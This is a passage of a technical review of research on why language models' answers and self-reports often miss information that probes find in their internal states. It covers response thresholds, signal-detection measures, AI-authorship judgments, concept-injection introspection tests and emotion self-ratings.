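Villuri and colleagues tested only synthetic tasks in English and models with at most 8 billion parameters. Yan, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer*, tried a similar repair on several reasoning benchmarks, some of them written by people. Most had three answers: true, false and unknown. On one set of puzzles, a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters chose "unknown" 999 times out of 1,000. In one case where "true" was correct, the scores were −5.89 for true, −6.18 for false and −3.49 for unknown. Adding 3.25 to every "true" score and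 1.55 to every "false" score changed these to −2.64, −4.63 and −3.49, which made "true" the highest-scoring answer.

Yan and colleagues chose these two numbers without labels, by making the three answers about equally common. On ProofWriter, a set of logic problems in plain English, accuracy rose from 33.4% to 67.8%, and 25 examples gave almost all of the gain. Randomly reassigning the corrected answers among the problems lowered accuracy by about 30 points, so the improvement didn't come just from using each answer equally often. A Pythia model with 12 billion parameters was at chance both before and after the correction.

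The scoring method can also greatly affect the gap, as it did on the puzzles where the model nearly always chose "unknown". The model's corrected accuracy on these puzzles was 60.2%, well short of the probe's 83.0%. Yan and colleagues had scored each answer together with the closing tag that followed it. When they compared only the scores of the three answer words, the model got 57.4% right without any correction, so much of the collapse came from including the closing tag in the score.

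*Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gap in a study of whether a model can recognise medical emergencies. A probe had an AUC of 0.982, but the model flagged only 45.1% of the dangerous cases. The paper calls this a gap of 53 percentage points between knowledge and action, but that figure comes from subtracting a hit rate from an AUC, which are different measures. The model also flagged 15.6% of the harmless cases. Together, the two rates give a d′ of about 0.89, equivalent to an AUC of 0.73, and a criterion of about 0.57, which means the model leaned towards not flagging cases. The gap between the two AUCs is about 0.25.

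Even this figure is probably too high. The program that classified the model's replies looked for keywords and missed advice such as contacting "the patient's healthcare provider". With a better program, the measured hit rate rose to 72.9%. The probe may also have relied on the source of each case, because 132 of the 144 dangerous cases came from a set written by a doctor, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A probe that recognised only the source would have an AUC of 0.83.

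In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions*, Park, Pyun and Jo (2025) explain the gap instead by poor alignment between the directions encoding the correct answer and those encoding the model's choice. Probes were about 20 percentage points more accurate than the models on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, but there was almost no difference on most tests of factual knowledge. They found that the two sets of directions became nearly perpendicular in later layers, but a wide angle doesn't show that either set works badly.

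One of their results looks more like a misplaced threshold. "Undetermined" was the correct answer to about half the questions in a test of social bias, but a Llama model chose it only 13–27% of the time, while the probe chose it 38–51% of the time. Adding a constant to the score for "undetermined" would show how much of this gap a misplaced threshold explains.

A shift in the yes and no scores can also make a model appear to have an ability it lacks. *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) describes tests of whether models can detect a concept that researchers have added to their internal states. The models seemed to succeed because the added concept raised the score for "yes" on every yes-or-no question. By contrast, in *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, and its detection rate rose from 0.3% to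 39.9% while false alarms rose by only 0.6 percentage points. If there were no false alarms before, a lower threshold on a signal with a d′ of about 2.3 would account for both changes.

### When models write their own answers

Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what researchers have called hidden knowledge is already in the output logits. That is true of their logic task, but the conclusion is too broad, because Gekhman and colleagues had compared their probe with scores from the output probabilities and still found a large gap.

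Their objection to probing freely written answers is stronger. When their models had to write conclusions, visible features such as length predicted correctness at least as well as the probe did. This held even when the researchers graded answers by keywords (AUCs of 0.870 and 0.856 on new problems). Adding the internal states to these features didn't improve the predictions. Before the model had written anything, a few measures of the problem's difficulty, such as the number of premises, predicted success better than any probe.

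*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) reports a similar result for programs that detect factual errors in models' answers. Wrong answers tended to be longer, and length alone often detected them as well as more sophisticated methods did. This is a problem for the results of Orgad and colleagues. Their models also wrote freely, and they mainly compared their probes with output probabilities and the models' judgements of their own answers. A probe can do better than both by detecting how an answer is written. This is less of a problem for the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because their candidate answers were short names, which vary little in length or completeness.

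## Gaps in which the answer misses or reverses the signal

When only the threshold is misplaced, the model's margins still put most cases in the right order. In other gaps, the margins put the cases in no useful order, or in the wrong one. A misplaced threshold can't cause this, because moving the threshold amounts to adding the same constant to every margin, which leaves their order, and therefore the AUC, unchanged. An AUC below 0.5 corresponds to a negative sensitivity, d′ = √2 · z(AUC), which no choice of threshold can produce.

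Yes-or-no answers alone don't show that a model is below chance. That claim requires the margins. Suppose negative cases have margins with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, while positive cases have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 2. The AUC is 0.59, slightly better than guessing. But with a cut-off of −2, the model says yes to 89% of the positive cases and 98% of the negative ones, which gives an apparent d′ of −0.75.

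### Human or AI authorship

Laubrock used margins to compare how six base models, with 4 to 12 billion parameters, and their post-trained versions judge whether a human or an AI wrote a German text. A base model has only learned to predict text. Post-training turns it into an assistant, first by having it imitate example dialogues (supervised fine-tuning) and usually later by rewarding preferred answers. The texts were students' chat messages, newspaper segments and textbook summaries, paired with AI-written counterparts.

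Probes separated the two classes well in all three collections, but so did word counts. The models' own margins were mostly close to chance, and some were clearly below it. On the newspaper segments, the post-trained 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model had a d′ of −1.01, which corresponds to an AUC of about 0.24. This means that in about three out of four pairs of one human and one AI text, the model preferred the answer "AI" more strongly for the human text.

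In 23 of 36 conditions, a model gave the same one-word answer to more than 95% of the texts. Under the equal-width model, moving the threshold would not fix Qwen3's answers, although answers this uniform suggest a threshold problem. With its threshold at the midpoint between the two classes, Qwen3 would be correct only 31% of the time on a balanced set.

A pilot study with commercial models shows how similar answers can have different causes. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the AI chat messages but labeled at most 7% and 14% of their own messages as AI, respectively. Opus's confidence ratings still separated AI from human messages well, with an AUC between 0.69 and 0.90 depending on the prompt, as one would expect if its threshold for answering "AI" were too high. The smaller GPT-5.4-mini also rarely answered "AI", but its ratings had an AUC between 0.20 and 0.34, which means it tended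 to rate human messages as more likely to be AI than the actual AI messages.

Post-training lowered the sensitivity of the open models' answers by 0.34 on average (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56). Sensitivity fell in 14 of the 18 comparisons that used the same prompt for the base and post-trained versions. But two model families barely changed, and only 8 of the 18 comparisons showed a decrease under all three wordings that Laubrock tried. Where developers had released intermediate versions, most of the change had occurred by the end of supervised fine-tuning. Putting 16 labelled examples in the prompt improved most models, but the post-trained versions remained less sensitive than the base versions.

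After post-training, most of these models treated long words, many nouns and low readability as signs of AI in the chats. But the AI messages in this collection were written to sound like a private group chat, and they were less formal than the students' messages. A model that applied outdated assumptions about AI writing to every text would therefore score below chance here, so a below-chance score doesn't show that a model recognises AI text and then gives the opposite answer.

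### Telling the models how many texts are AI

Laubrock also tested whether signal detection theory describes these judgments at all. A sentence in the prompt gave the share of AI texts as either 20% or 80%, which should move the criterion and leave sensitivity alone. An ideal observer adds the odds of the base rate to the evidence from the text, so its margin should rise by the same amount for every text:

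ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 ≈ 2.77

The criterion moved towards "AI" in 48 of 72 comparisons. In the other 24, the model gave nearly every text the same answer at either share, so the measured criterion could not move. Sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, so the theory holds approximately.

The base models reacted too weakly to information about the base rate. Their margins rose by only 0.18 to 1.40, though by almost the same amount for every text. After post-training, five of the six models reacted too strongly, with average rises between 3.67 and 10.93 that varied considerably from text to text. Part of this increase arose because the post-trained models had more extreme margins for everything. But an uneven rise can also change the order of the texts, so the base-rate information no longer affected only the criterion.

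### Exchanging layers and states

The base and fine-tuned versions of a model share an architecture and starting weights, so researchers can combine their layers. Laubrock joined the lower layers of one version to the upper layers of the other, a technique called model stitching. On the textbook summaries, the base version of Apertus, an open model with 32 layers, had a d′ of 0.43 and the fine-tuned version −0.04. A hybrid with 8 base layers below 24 fine-tuned ones scored 0.59, and the reverse hybrid scored −0.50.

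If fine-tuning had changed only the last step before the answer, the upper layers would have determined these results. The exact scores are less reliable because both hybrids scored outside the range of the two original versions. When scores are near chance, even a small disturbance can change the order of the texts.

A second technique, activation patching, replaces one version's internal states at chosen positions with those of the other. Halfway through the network, swapping the states at the positions of the text had no effect. Swapping those at the later positions, which contain the question and the cue for the answer, transferred the whole difference between the versions. The base version of Apertus fell from 0.43 to −0.42, and the fine-tuned version rose from −0.04 to 0.41. In the lower layers of Apertus, the states of the text carried part of the difference, but in OLMo 2, the other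 model tested, they carried none. Fine-tuning had therefore mainly changed what the later positions took from the text.

### When fine-tuning repairs the answers

Post-training had the opposite effect on negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China." Probes separated true from false statements perfectly in the base models, but the models' answers had a d′ of only 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus. Both base models answered "False" to nearly everything. After supervised fine-tuning, d′ rose to 3.36 for OLMo 2 and to 4.54, the highest measurable value, for Apertus.

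Laubrock found a likely source of the reversal by training a probe on simple statements without "not" and applying it to negated ones. In the base models, the probe tended to rank false negated statements above true ones, with a d′ of −1.28 for OLMo 2 and −1.43 for Apertus. It had found a direction that encodes whether the city and the country belong together, regardless of negation. The models' answers may have depended on the same direction, though Laubrock did not check this for individual statements.

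Fine-tuning sometimes repaired the encoding of the statement rather than the readout. In OLMo 2, transplanting only the fine-tuned model's layer-12 states for the statement into the base model produced 82% of the improvement, so the base model's upper layers could already use a well-encoded negation. In Apertus, the same transplant never produced more than 23%, and most of the improvement came from the positions after the statement.

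The fine-tuning data for both models contained thousands of requests to judge statements as true or false, but a pattern search found no requests to judge whether a text came from an AI. Such a search can miss requests with unusual wording, and the correlation doesn't establish a cause, so Laubrock manipulated the training data directly.

All the training runs started from the base version of OLMo 2 and used the same 20,000 ordinary conversations. Some runs added about 2,000 judgments of whether German news articles came from a human or an AI, with either correct or random labels. The resulting d′ values were:

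| Test texts | No judgments added | Correct labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| New articles from the same source | −0.30 | 4.28 | 0.13 |
| Newspaper segments | −0.06 | 2.18 | −0.06 |
| Textbook summaries | −0.12 | 1.39 | 0.03 |
| Chat messages | 0.04 | −0.58 | −0.21 |

Models trained on correctly labeled news gave wrong answers about chats. A probe could still classify the chats after this training (d′ = 1.32), so the training had not removed the information. Laubrock then fitted a probe to news in the base model and applied it to each chat message. Its scores correlated at 0.68 with the answers of the models trained on correct labels, but at only 0.04 with those of the models trained on random labels. The models trained on correct labels had learned to use features that indicate AI writing in news and applied them to chats, where the same features indicate human writing.

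A small amount of accurate training can therefore produce a below-chance readout. The original post-training may have lowered sensitivity in a different way, because the 20,000 ordinary conversations did not reproduce that decline.

### Asking models whether something has changed inside them

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, asked eight models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters about their own computation, rather than about the authorship or truth of a text in the prompt. On each trial, the model received a question from a standard test while Ferrara altered its internal states at one layer. The model then had to report whether its computation had changed and state its confidence.

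The tests included sham runs, in which nothing was altered, so that a model earned no credit for always reporting a change. A second control altered the states in a random direction, at a strength chosen to disturb the model's next-token probabilities as much as the targeted change did. Without this matching, a model might seem to detect a particular alteration when it was only responding to the disruption. The matching worked for Qwen2.5-7B. For Mistral-7B, the random change was about 40% more disruptive than the targeted one, and the other six models received random changes of a standard size instead.

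No model reliably distinguished altered from sham runs. Across all eight models, 508 pairs of runs gave a d′ of 0.000. The most precise estimate, an AUC of about 0.5007, comes from 11,216 pairs with Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. To show that the effect was negligible rather than merely undetected, Ferrara used an equivalence test, which ruled out an advantage over guessing of 0.15 percentage points or more.

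The states contained the information. Linear probes distinguished altered from sham runs with 95.8% accuracy in Qwen and 75.0% in Mistral at the altered layer, and made no errors on 48 test cases at several later layers. Ferrara also trained a copy of Qwen on 400 altered and 400 sham examples. The trained copy answered correctly on all 100 sham runs and all 100 altered runs, whose alterations it had not seen in training. The reported d′ of 5.15 is the highest value that the usual correction allows with 100 runs of each kind.

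Ferrara concludes that the failure lies in the path from internal state to verbal report. The probes only partly support this, because they averaged the states over all positions of the prompt and so don't show that the signal had reached the position where the answer forms. The trained copy shows that the model can learn to report the alteration, but training may have created the path it uses to do so.

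The equivalence bound also covers only what the models said. In the eight-model test, on every altered run and every sham run with a readable reply, Qwen answered that nothing had changed. Its AUC was 0.5 because every comparison was a tie, and a tie counts as half. As with the model that answered yes to every logic problem, the constant answer doesn't show how sensitive the model's internal states are.

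Qwen's confidence averaged 0.858 on sham runs and 0.620 on altered ones, and separated the two with an AUC of 0.647. This again suggests a threshold, since some of the signal reached a graded part of the report without ever changing the "no". But the signal is weak. An AUC of 0.647 corresponds to a d′ of about 0.53, and the best cut-off would be correct about 60% of the time. Any disturbance might lower a model's confidence, and Ferrara found a clear effect of this kind in only one of the eight models.

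Some models' answers did respond to the random perturbations. Phi-4 reported a change on 58% of runs with a random perturbation but on only about 30% with the targeted one, which its reports did not distinguish from a sham. Its reports therefore seem to have depended on the kind of perturbation, so it is risky to generalise from a failure with one kind.

### Concept injection

In 2025, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic reported that Claude models can sometimes detect a concept that researchers have added to their internal states. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment with two of the largest open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. The method has three steps:

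1. Record the model's states for a prompt about a concept, such as bread, and subtract its states for neutral prompts. The difference is a vector, v.
2. Tell the model that a researcher will inject a "thought" into its network on half of the trials, then ask whether it detects one and what the thought is about.
3. On injection trials, add α · v to the states at one layer, starting just before the question. The number α sets the strength.

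Across 821 concepts, Qwen's detection rate at its best layer was 53.9% and Llama's was 31.7%, counting only coherent replies. Without an injection, Qwen reported a thought in 0 of 30 trials and Llama in 0 of 50. With so few trials, Qwen's true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 10%, but even then its d′ would be about 1.4.

The models were much worse at naming the concept, with at most about 14% correct at any layer. Three quarters of Qwen's wrong guesses were "apple", whatever the injected concept was. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models detect that something is unusual but not what it is. They attribute the correct guesses to the injection itself, which pushes the model's output towards the concept.

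Two results support this explanation. When the injection stopped before the reply began, the detection rate hardly changed, but Qwen named the concept much less often for injections at most of the later layers. Correct guesses came later in a reply than wrong ones, by about 30 words in one condition, as if the injection took time to displace "apple". Michel and Lau suspected something similar of the blindsight patient GY.

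### A criterion that moves with the injection

*Detecting the Disturbance* found that injecting a concept can raise the score for "yes" on any question. Sham runs don't control for this bias, because it occurs only on the injection trials, which are also the positive cases. The margins then separate injection trials from sham trials even if the model has no information about its states.

Lederman and Mahowald tested for such a bias with 20 simple questions, most of which should be answered "no", such as whether most spiders have six legs. Injections hardly raised the rate of "yes" answers on most of them. One exception was the question of whether Qwen had a special interest in fruits, which it answered "yes" 22.7% of the time.

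Questions closer in form to the original gave less reassuring results. The researchers told Qwen that they could make it feel as if it had hands, then asked whether it had them. At one layer and strength, it said yes on 29% of injection trials. In the same condition, it agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, the models were also as likely to report a thought in another model, which they saw only through a transcript, as in themselves.

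At some layers, questions about the model's own injected thoughts still produced more yeses than any of these controls, so the bias doesn't explain everything. But the estimate depends heavily on the choice of control. Qwen's best detection rate gives a d′ of about 2.2 if the false-alarm rate comes from the trials without an injection, but only about 0.65 if it is the 29% from the question about hands. The comparison is rough because the detection rate is an average over several injection strengths.

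### Altered states or anything unusual?

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) question what the models detect even when they are not simply biased. They added a condition in which they told the model in the prompt that it was obsessed with a concept, but did not intervene on its internal states. Llama-3.1-70B and Gemma-3-27B, which had detected injections with few false alarms, also labelled many of these trials as injections. When the models could choose between an altered prompt, an altered state and no change, they failed to distinguish altered prompts from altered states.

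This is good evidence that the models respond to anomalies in general. But the text is identical on injection and sham trials, so any difference in the answer must come from the internal states, not from an anomaly in the text. A person who can't tell whether a drug or a missed lunch has made them hungry may still report the hunger accurately. Singh and colleagues accept that the information comes from the states, but they use "introspection" for a second-order process, in which one computation monitors another. Every answer a model gives depends on its internal states, even without such monitoring.

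Ji-An and colleagues tested whether a model could monitor its own states. They trained a probe on those states to separate ethical from unethical actions, showed the model sentences labelled by the probe, and asked it to predict the label of a new sentence. The model succeeded, but it had probably learned to judge ethics from the examples, which doesn't require monitoring. In their relabelled control, Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the probe, so that it defined an arbitrary direction in the model's states. The model's accuracy then fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label.

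The control is stronger evidence against the original inference than it is evidence that the model lacks access to its internal states. An arbitrary direction among thousands of dimensions is hard to learn from a limited number of examples, even with full access to every state.

### Confidence in one's own answers

The strongest positive evidence concerns the quality of the model's answers. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, had Gemma 3 27B answer 7,227 trivia questions and state its confidence. They later showed the model each of its answers and asked whether the answer was correct. The probabilities that the model had assigned to the words of its answer predicted this verdict with an AUC of 0.668. Adding its stated confidence raised the AUC to 0.832. Among wrong answers, the probabilities did no better than chance (0.481), but stated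 confidence still predicted which errors the model would recognise (0.737).

The stated confidence must therefore reflect something besides how readily the model produced the words. But these figures measure agreement between two of the model's reports, which may share mistakes. Stated confidence was no better than the word probabilities at predicting whether the answer was correct (0.74 against 0.76).

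The criterion behind the verdicts was also too lenient. Gemma accepted 98% of its correct answers and 68% of its wrong ones, which Kumaran and colleagues summarise as a d′ of 1.67 and a c of −1.34. Some leniency makes sense, because about three quarters of the answers were correct. But if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, the best c would be about −0.67, at which Gemma would accept only 43% of its wrong answers.

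Even when verbal confidence is informative, it omits some of the information a probe can find. A probe at the line break after the answer predicted the verdicts better than any combination of the model's reports, word probabilities and actual accuracy (0.986 against 0.908). Among the wrong answers that the model changed, the probe also predicted which would become correct, with an AUC of 0.614, while the reports and word probabilities did not help (0.475).

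### What would reconcile the findings

Ferrara's models were much smaller than those of Lederman and Mahowald, and the alterations did not correspond to any concept. If detection depends as little on content as the guesses of "apple" suggest, the lack of a concept should matter less than model size and the strength and kind of alteration. Applying the same alterations at several strengths to small and large models would test this.

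The negative and positive results are also compatible if models register disturbance in degrees but report it only when it is very strong. Lederman and Mahowald applied the final readout to the middle layers on trials where Qwen3-235B and Llama denied an injection. The odds of "yes" in those layers were often 10 to 1,000 times higher than on trials without an injection, but later layers suppressed them. On unrelated questions, injections tended to lower the odds of "yes". Singh and colleagues also cite work by Macar and colleagues, who raised detection reports by about 75% by adding a learned bias vector that left the underlying computation largely intact. The effect of the document about introspection in Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' experiment fits the same explanation.

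A strict criterion would not explain why Ferrara's probe did so much better than Qwen's confidence, unless most of the signal never reached the readout. Recording the margin between "yes" and "no" on altered and sham runs would help to separate these possibilities, as it helped Villuri and colleagues distinguish concealment from miscalibration. If the margin differs between the runs but the answer stays the same, researchers can ask a matching question whose answer is always no, such as the one about hands. The margin should rise equally on both questions if the injection merely makes the model more likely to say "yes" to anything, but more on the question about its own states if the model registers the disturbance.

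## Self-ratings and probe scores that move in opposite directions

*Don't Ask* (Martorell and Bianchi, 2026) studied states that arise during conversation, where researchers don't know what a correct report would be, as they do when they inject a concept into a model. Eight open models with 1 to 27 billion parameters chatted with a simulated user while the researchers tracked each model's self-ratings and probe scores for happiness, interest, focus and impulsivity. On average, three of the four probe scores fell while the matching self-ratings rose, which has the form of a double dissociation.

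### Ten turns, two measures

Each model held 100 conversations of ten turns, on topics such as moving to a new city or a rejected job application. At every turn, Martorell and Bianchi copied the conversation and, in the copy, asked the model to rate, for example, "how happy you are right now" from 0 to 9. They discarded the copy after the model answered, so the original conversation contained no rating questions.

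The models chose the same few digits again and again. The researchers therefore calculated each rating from the probabilities of all ten digits:

r = 0 · p(0) + 1 · p(1) + … + 9 · p(9)

In one conversation, a Llama model with 8 billion parameters answered 5, but its rating by this formula was 5.29. Like the logit margin, r preserves differences that the written answer doesn't show.

For the probes, each model answered 20 to 24 neutral questions under two opposite sets of instructions, such as to be sad and to be happy. The difference between the average internal states, adjusted for how much each entry varied, gave the probe its direction. The researchers then averaged the probe's score over each response in the conversations, before any rating question. These are the average changes from the first turn to the tenth:

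| | Wellbeing | Interest | Focus | Impulsivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating (points) | +0.70 | +0.86 | +0.46 | +0.30 |
| Probe score (standard deviations) | −0.63 | −0.51 | −0.33 | +0.64 |

The rating clearly rose and the probe score clearly fell in six of the eight models for wellbeing and interest, but in only four for focus. In Qwen 2.5 7B, both measures of interest rose. Much of the change in the probe scores came between the first two turns. From the second turn on, the focus probe score hardly changed (−0.04).

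### Does the proof apply?

Opposite changes in self-ratings and probe scores rule out a single source for both only if both measures depend on that source at the same moment, neither measure falls as the source rises, and the way each measure depends on the source stays the same.

Schmidt's rule also requires the two measures to concern the same distinction, but here the rating question is about a feeling, while the probe separates two ways of writing. The instructions for the sad responses told the model to feel sad, but also to let the sadness show mostly in phrasing and cadence. The instructions for boredom asked for minimal responses. A model's replies could therefore become drier over ten turns without any change in the feeling it is asked to rate.

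Steering can test whether the ratings rise with their supposed source. When Martorell and Bianchi steered the models along a probe's direction throughout the conversation, including the question and answer, the rating moved the expected way in 25 of the 32 combinations of model and concept. It didn't clearly move in five, which the proof allows, and it moved the wrong way in the other two. For example, steering the smallest Gemma model towards impulsivity lowered its impulsivity rating by 4.6 points.

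The requirement that each measure keep working the same way is harder to check. Suppose that both measures depend on one state, s, but that each also has an offset that changes with the turn, t:

rating = a · s + bₜ

probe score = s + kₜ

If s stays constant while bₜ rises and kₜ falls, the rating rises and the probe score falls although the state hasn't changed. The offset bₜ is a response bias in the ratings, and kₜ is the same kind of bias in the probe scores. Martorell and Bianchi tested the probes on later turns by having the models rewrite responses in, for example, the happiest or saddest way possible. The probes still separated the two versions well, but this test would have missed an offset that shifted both versions' scores equally.

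Comparing different conversations at the same turn removes both offsets. Conversations with higher probe scores still get only slightly higher ratings, and the relationship would be stronger if the rating and the probe both measured s well. For wellbeing, a rise of one standard deviation in the probe score goes with a rise of 0.11 standard deviations in the rating. For the other three states, the rise in the rating is 0.02 or 0.03. Noise in the probe is unlikely to be the main reason, because the probe's scores at the start of one reply correlate at 0.41 to 0.58 with its scores at the start of the next. A drifting response bias may therefore contribute to the opposite trends, but it can't explain why the ratings are so weakly related to the probe scores.

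This comparison also shows that pooling turns can mislead. With all turns pooled, 11 of the 32 associations between rating and probe score were significantly negative. One of these was for wellbeing in the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, even though the association at any given turn was slightly positive. A researcher who saw only the pooled data might conclude that this model reports the opposite of its state.

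### The effect of asking

The proof requires the probe score and the rating to come from a single moment, and this is the requirement that most clearly fails. The probe score comes from the response before the rating question, and the rating comes from the computation after it. To find out what effect the question has, Martorell and Bianchi read the probe at the marker that opens the model's next message. This marker follows the rating question in the copy of the conversation and the user's next message in the real one.

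The question moved the probe score by a median of 3.1 standard deviations, several times the drift over a whole conversation. The table gives the average shifts, along with how strongly the rating depends on the probe score before and after the question (in standard deviations of rating per standard deviation of probe score):

| | Wellbeing | Interest | Focus | Impulsivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
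| Shift after the question about the state | −2.81 | −5.27 | −1.10 | +2.96 |
| Shift after a question about length | −2.85 | −5.23 | −1.44 | +2.74 |
| Link with the probe before the question | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Link with the probe after the question | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Asking how long the last response was had almost the same effect as asking how happy the model was, so the shift can't come from the model examining its feelings. A more likely cause is the question format. The model had to answer every question with only a number, and the probe score at the opening marker partly reflects the reply that follows. The researchers had told the models to write minimal replies when bored, and a single digit is about as minimal as a reply can be. This may be why interest shows the largest shift. Letting the model reply in a full sentence would test this explanation.

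The question also changes how the conversations rank by probe score, which an equal shift in every conversation would not do. After the question, the probe scores correlate at only 0.00 to 0.17 with those at the same point in the undisturbed conversations. The earlier conversation still has some influence, since the rating and the probe score after the question agree more closely in later turns.

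Among the combinations with a significant positive link, probe scores taken before the question explained 2.0% of the variance in the ratings, and scores taken after it explained 13.6%. Selecting significant results inflates both figures. Across all 32 combinations they were 1.0% and 8.4%, so even the later scores left more than 90% of the variance unexplained. Some increase is expected, because the researchers took the later score at the position where the model computes its rating.

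The question was about "right now", so the models may not have been rating the earlier state that the probe measured. Martorell and Bianchi therefore also asked how the model had felt while writing its last response. This strengthened the link with the earlier probe score by at most 0.05.

### When people report their emotions

Asking a person about their state can change it too. Kassam and Mendes (2013), in *The Effects of Measuring Emotion*, had people count backwards in steps of seven or thirteen while an evaluator criticised them, in an irritated tone meant to cause anger or a warm one meant to cause shame. Half rated their emotions before and after the task, and the others answered questions about their use of technology.

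During a memory task that followed, cardiac output (the amount of blood the heart pumps per minute) rose about five times as much in the angered participants who had not reported their emotions as in those who had. The blood vessels of the non-reporting group also relaxed, while those of the reporting group tightened. Reporting made no significant difference to these measures in the shame condition or in a condition without criticism. The size of the effect is uncertain because each of the two anger groups had only 17 or 18 people.

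The content of the questions mattered in this experiment, because questions about technology served as the control, whereas the models' probe scores shifted whatever the question was about. *Can words heal?* (Constantinou, Van Den Houte and colleagues, 2014) offers a closer parallel. When 61 students looked at pleasant and unpleasant pictures, they felt less if they labelled either a picture's emotion or its non-emotional content. Labelling can also have the opposite effect. In *Your emotion or mine*, people who labelled their own emotions while looking at emotional faces showed stronger brain responses and said that the faces came to feel more emotional.

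Kassam and Mendes had to compare different people, because nobody can have the same first experience both with and without being asked about it. A language model can continue the same conversation with and without the question, so researchers can measure the question's effect on each conversation and then delete the question so that it doesn't affect anything later.

### Steering before and after the question

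The ratings might still depend on the earlier state in a way that a correlation misses. Martorell and Bianchi tested this in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model by steering it at different points. Steering only the response before the question moved the probe score there by 9 to 16 standard deviations but moved the rating by no more than 0.05 points. Steering from the question onward moved the rating by 0.47 to 1.86 points, or 68% to 104% of the effect of steering throughout.

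Focus was a partial exception. Steering the whole conversation before the question moved its rating by 0.81 points, compared with at most 0.04 for the other three states. The model can access the altered states through attention when it computes its rating, but it seems to make little use of them, at least along the directions the probes found. This is stronger evidence than the weak correlations, though it comes from one small model.

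Steering in a random direction can also change a rating. In the same model, the probe's direction had a larger effect than any of 20 random directions for interest, focus and impulsivity, but seven of the 20 had a larger effect than the probe's direction for wellbeing. In the 1-billion-parameter Llama, only the wellbeing probe's direction had a larger effect than all the random ones. Some rating changes that seem to be responses to a particular state may therefore be caused by the general disturbance of steering.

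### Ratings of everything at once

A happiness rating that reflects happiness should follow the happiness probe more closely than the probes for interest, focus or impulsivity. Ratings were most strongly linked to their own probe in 9 of the 32 cases, and with four probes, chance would give 8. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the focus rating's link with the happiness probe was 0.67, while its link with the focus probe was 0.03. However, a more sensitive comparison of the sizes of the links found that they were slightly stronger overall for the matching probe.

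Similarity between the probes doesn't explain this, since the angles between their directions account for only 3% of the variation in the links between ratings and other probes. But the ratings resemble one another. Wellbeing and focus ratings correlate at 0.42, while the probe scores for wellbeing and focus correlate at −0.05 before the question and 0.16 after it.

The impulsivity ratings are nearly unrelated to the other three, which counts against the simplest explanation, a preference for high digits, because that would raise all four together. The ratings may instead reflect how well the conversation is going in general. The models' self-ratings are also linked to their ratings of the user, at 0.27 to 0.38. Their links to ratings of "the assistant", which is the model itself, are only a little higher for three of the states, and lower for focus.

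Larger models did somewhat better at rating different states differently and at distinguishing themselves from the user. But their ratings did not follow the state before the question any more closely, and were no more specific to the matching probe.

### Are the probes at fault?

The probes passed several tests. Martorell and Bianchi steered pairs of responses in opposite directions and asked another model which sounded happier, more interested and so on. The other model chose the expected response 63% to 97% of the time, with a median of 82%. When they told the models within the conversations to respond in a particular way, the probe scores moved in the expected direction in all 32 combinations, and significantly in 31.

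These tests show that the probes measure how a response sounds. The tests can't show that a model is happy, because the other model judged only the text and the instructions asked only for responses in a certain manner.

The direction of the drift is also less certain than the small margins of error suggest. An earlier version of the study used 40 conversations with the 3-billion-parameter Llama and found that the probe scores for interest and focus rose over the turns, as the ratings did. Probe scores from before the question correlated with the ratings at 0.40 to 0.76. In the later version, both scores fell in the same model, and their links with the ratings were between 0.01 and 0.06. The researchers had added conversations and changed how they built the probes, so it is hard to tell which change reversed the result. They also report that, without the adjustment for variance, some probes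 fail or reverse their sign over whole ranges of layers. This is a serious weakness because a finding that two measures move in opposite directions depends on the sign of each.

The ratings also have problems, both in this study and in others. In *Self-Reports Do Not Identify Self-Models*, Konrad altered the internal states of three open models and asked the models about the resulting emotion-like states. When the examples in the prompt came from a different alteration, the models' reports moved towards the answers in those examples.

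### A different state, a biased report or neither

The opposite drifts don't show that the models became less happy while claiming to be happier. If the ratings were a biased report of the earlier state, they should still put conversations in roughly the right order at any given turn, and they should change when researchers alter that state. They do neither to any useful extent.

The evidence fits better with the ratings being reports of the model's state after it reads the question. That would also make the double dissociation unremarkable, since the states before and after the question can easily change in opposite directions. But the ratings follow even the later state only loosely, and often follow the wrong probe, so it is too strong to call them reports of happiness or focus. They look more like a general judgement that the model forms when asked.

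A fairer test of the drift would compare the ratings with probe scores taken after the question, at the same turns. The question about length has a correct answer, so it could help measure any bias that grows over the conversation. If models' length ratings also rose when the responses were not getting longer, part of the apparent rise in wellbeing would come from how the models use the scale.

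## Interventions that change the report but not other uses of the information

Psychophysicists usually have to change what an observer sees in order to change what happens inside the observer. In the arrow experiments, for example, a small delay of the mask altered activity across much of the visual system. A researcher studying a language model can keep the text fixed, change the internal states along one direction, and see which behaviours change. Martorell and Bianchi did this by steering a model before or after a rating question.

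In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic applied the same idea to information about a text, such as its language. They changed what Claude Sonnet 4.5 said about a passage without changing its other uses of the same information. To do this, they first needed a way to find the directions in a model's internal states that affect what it says.

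### The Jacobian lens

An older method, the logit lens, multiplies a state from a middle layer by the matrix that normally produces the final scores, as if the remaining layers did nothing. This works fairly well near the end of the network. Earlier layers encode words along different directions, and there the highest-scoring tokens are often meaningless fragments. The Jacobian lens corrects for the difference in three steps:

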